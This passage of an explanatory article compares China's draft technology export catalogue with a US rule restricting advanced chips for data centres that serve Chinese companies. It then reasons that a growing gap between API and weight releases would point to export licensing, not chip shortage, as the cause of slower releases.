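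The American and Chinese rules are easy to confuse because both can affect a Chinese company's data centre abroad:

| | China's draft catalogue | US remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Listed technology leaving China | Advanced chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| Who needs the licence | The Chinese exporter | Whoever ships the chips |
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft, with interim registration in force | In force, with 90 days for existing data centres |
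| Likely effect on foreign users | Slower access to unpublished weights | Later models and less capacity |

The Chinese ministry wants to make it easy for companies to send technology to computing centres they build and run abroad, but the American rule makes it harder to equip those centres with the best chips. A Chinese developer could get a same-day automatic licence from Beijing and still have too few chips in Malaysia to serve its customers.

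If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, the order in which products appear will help indicate the cause. A chip shortage delays the whole model, so the API and the weights both come late. China's export rules don't cover an API hosted in China, so they can delay only the weights and copies for servers abroad. A growing gap between the release of the API and the release of the weights would therefore be more consistent with export licensing, although a developer may also hold back its weights for a few months to sell more API access.
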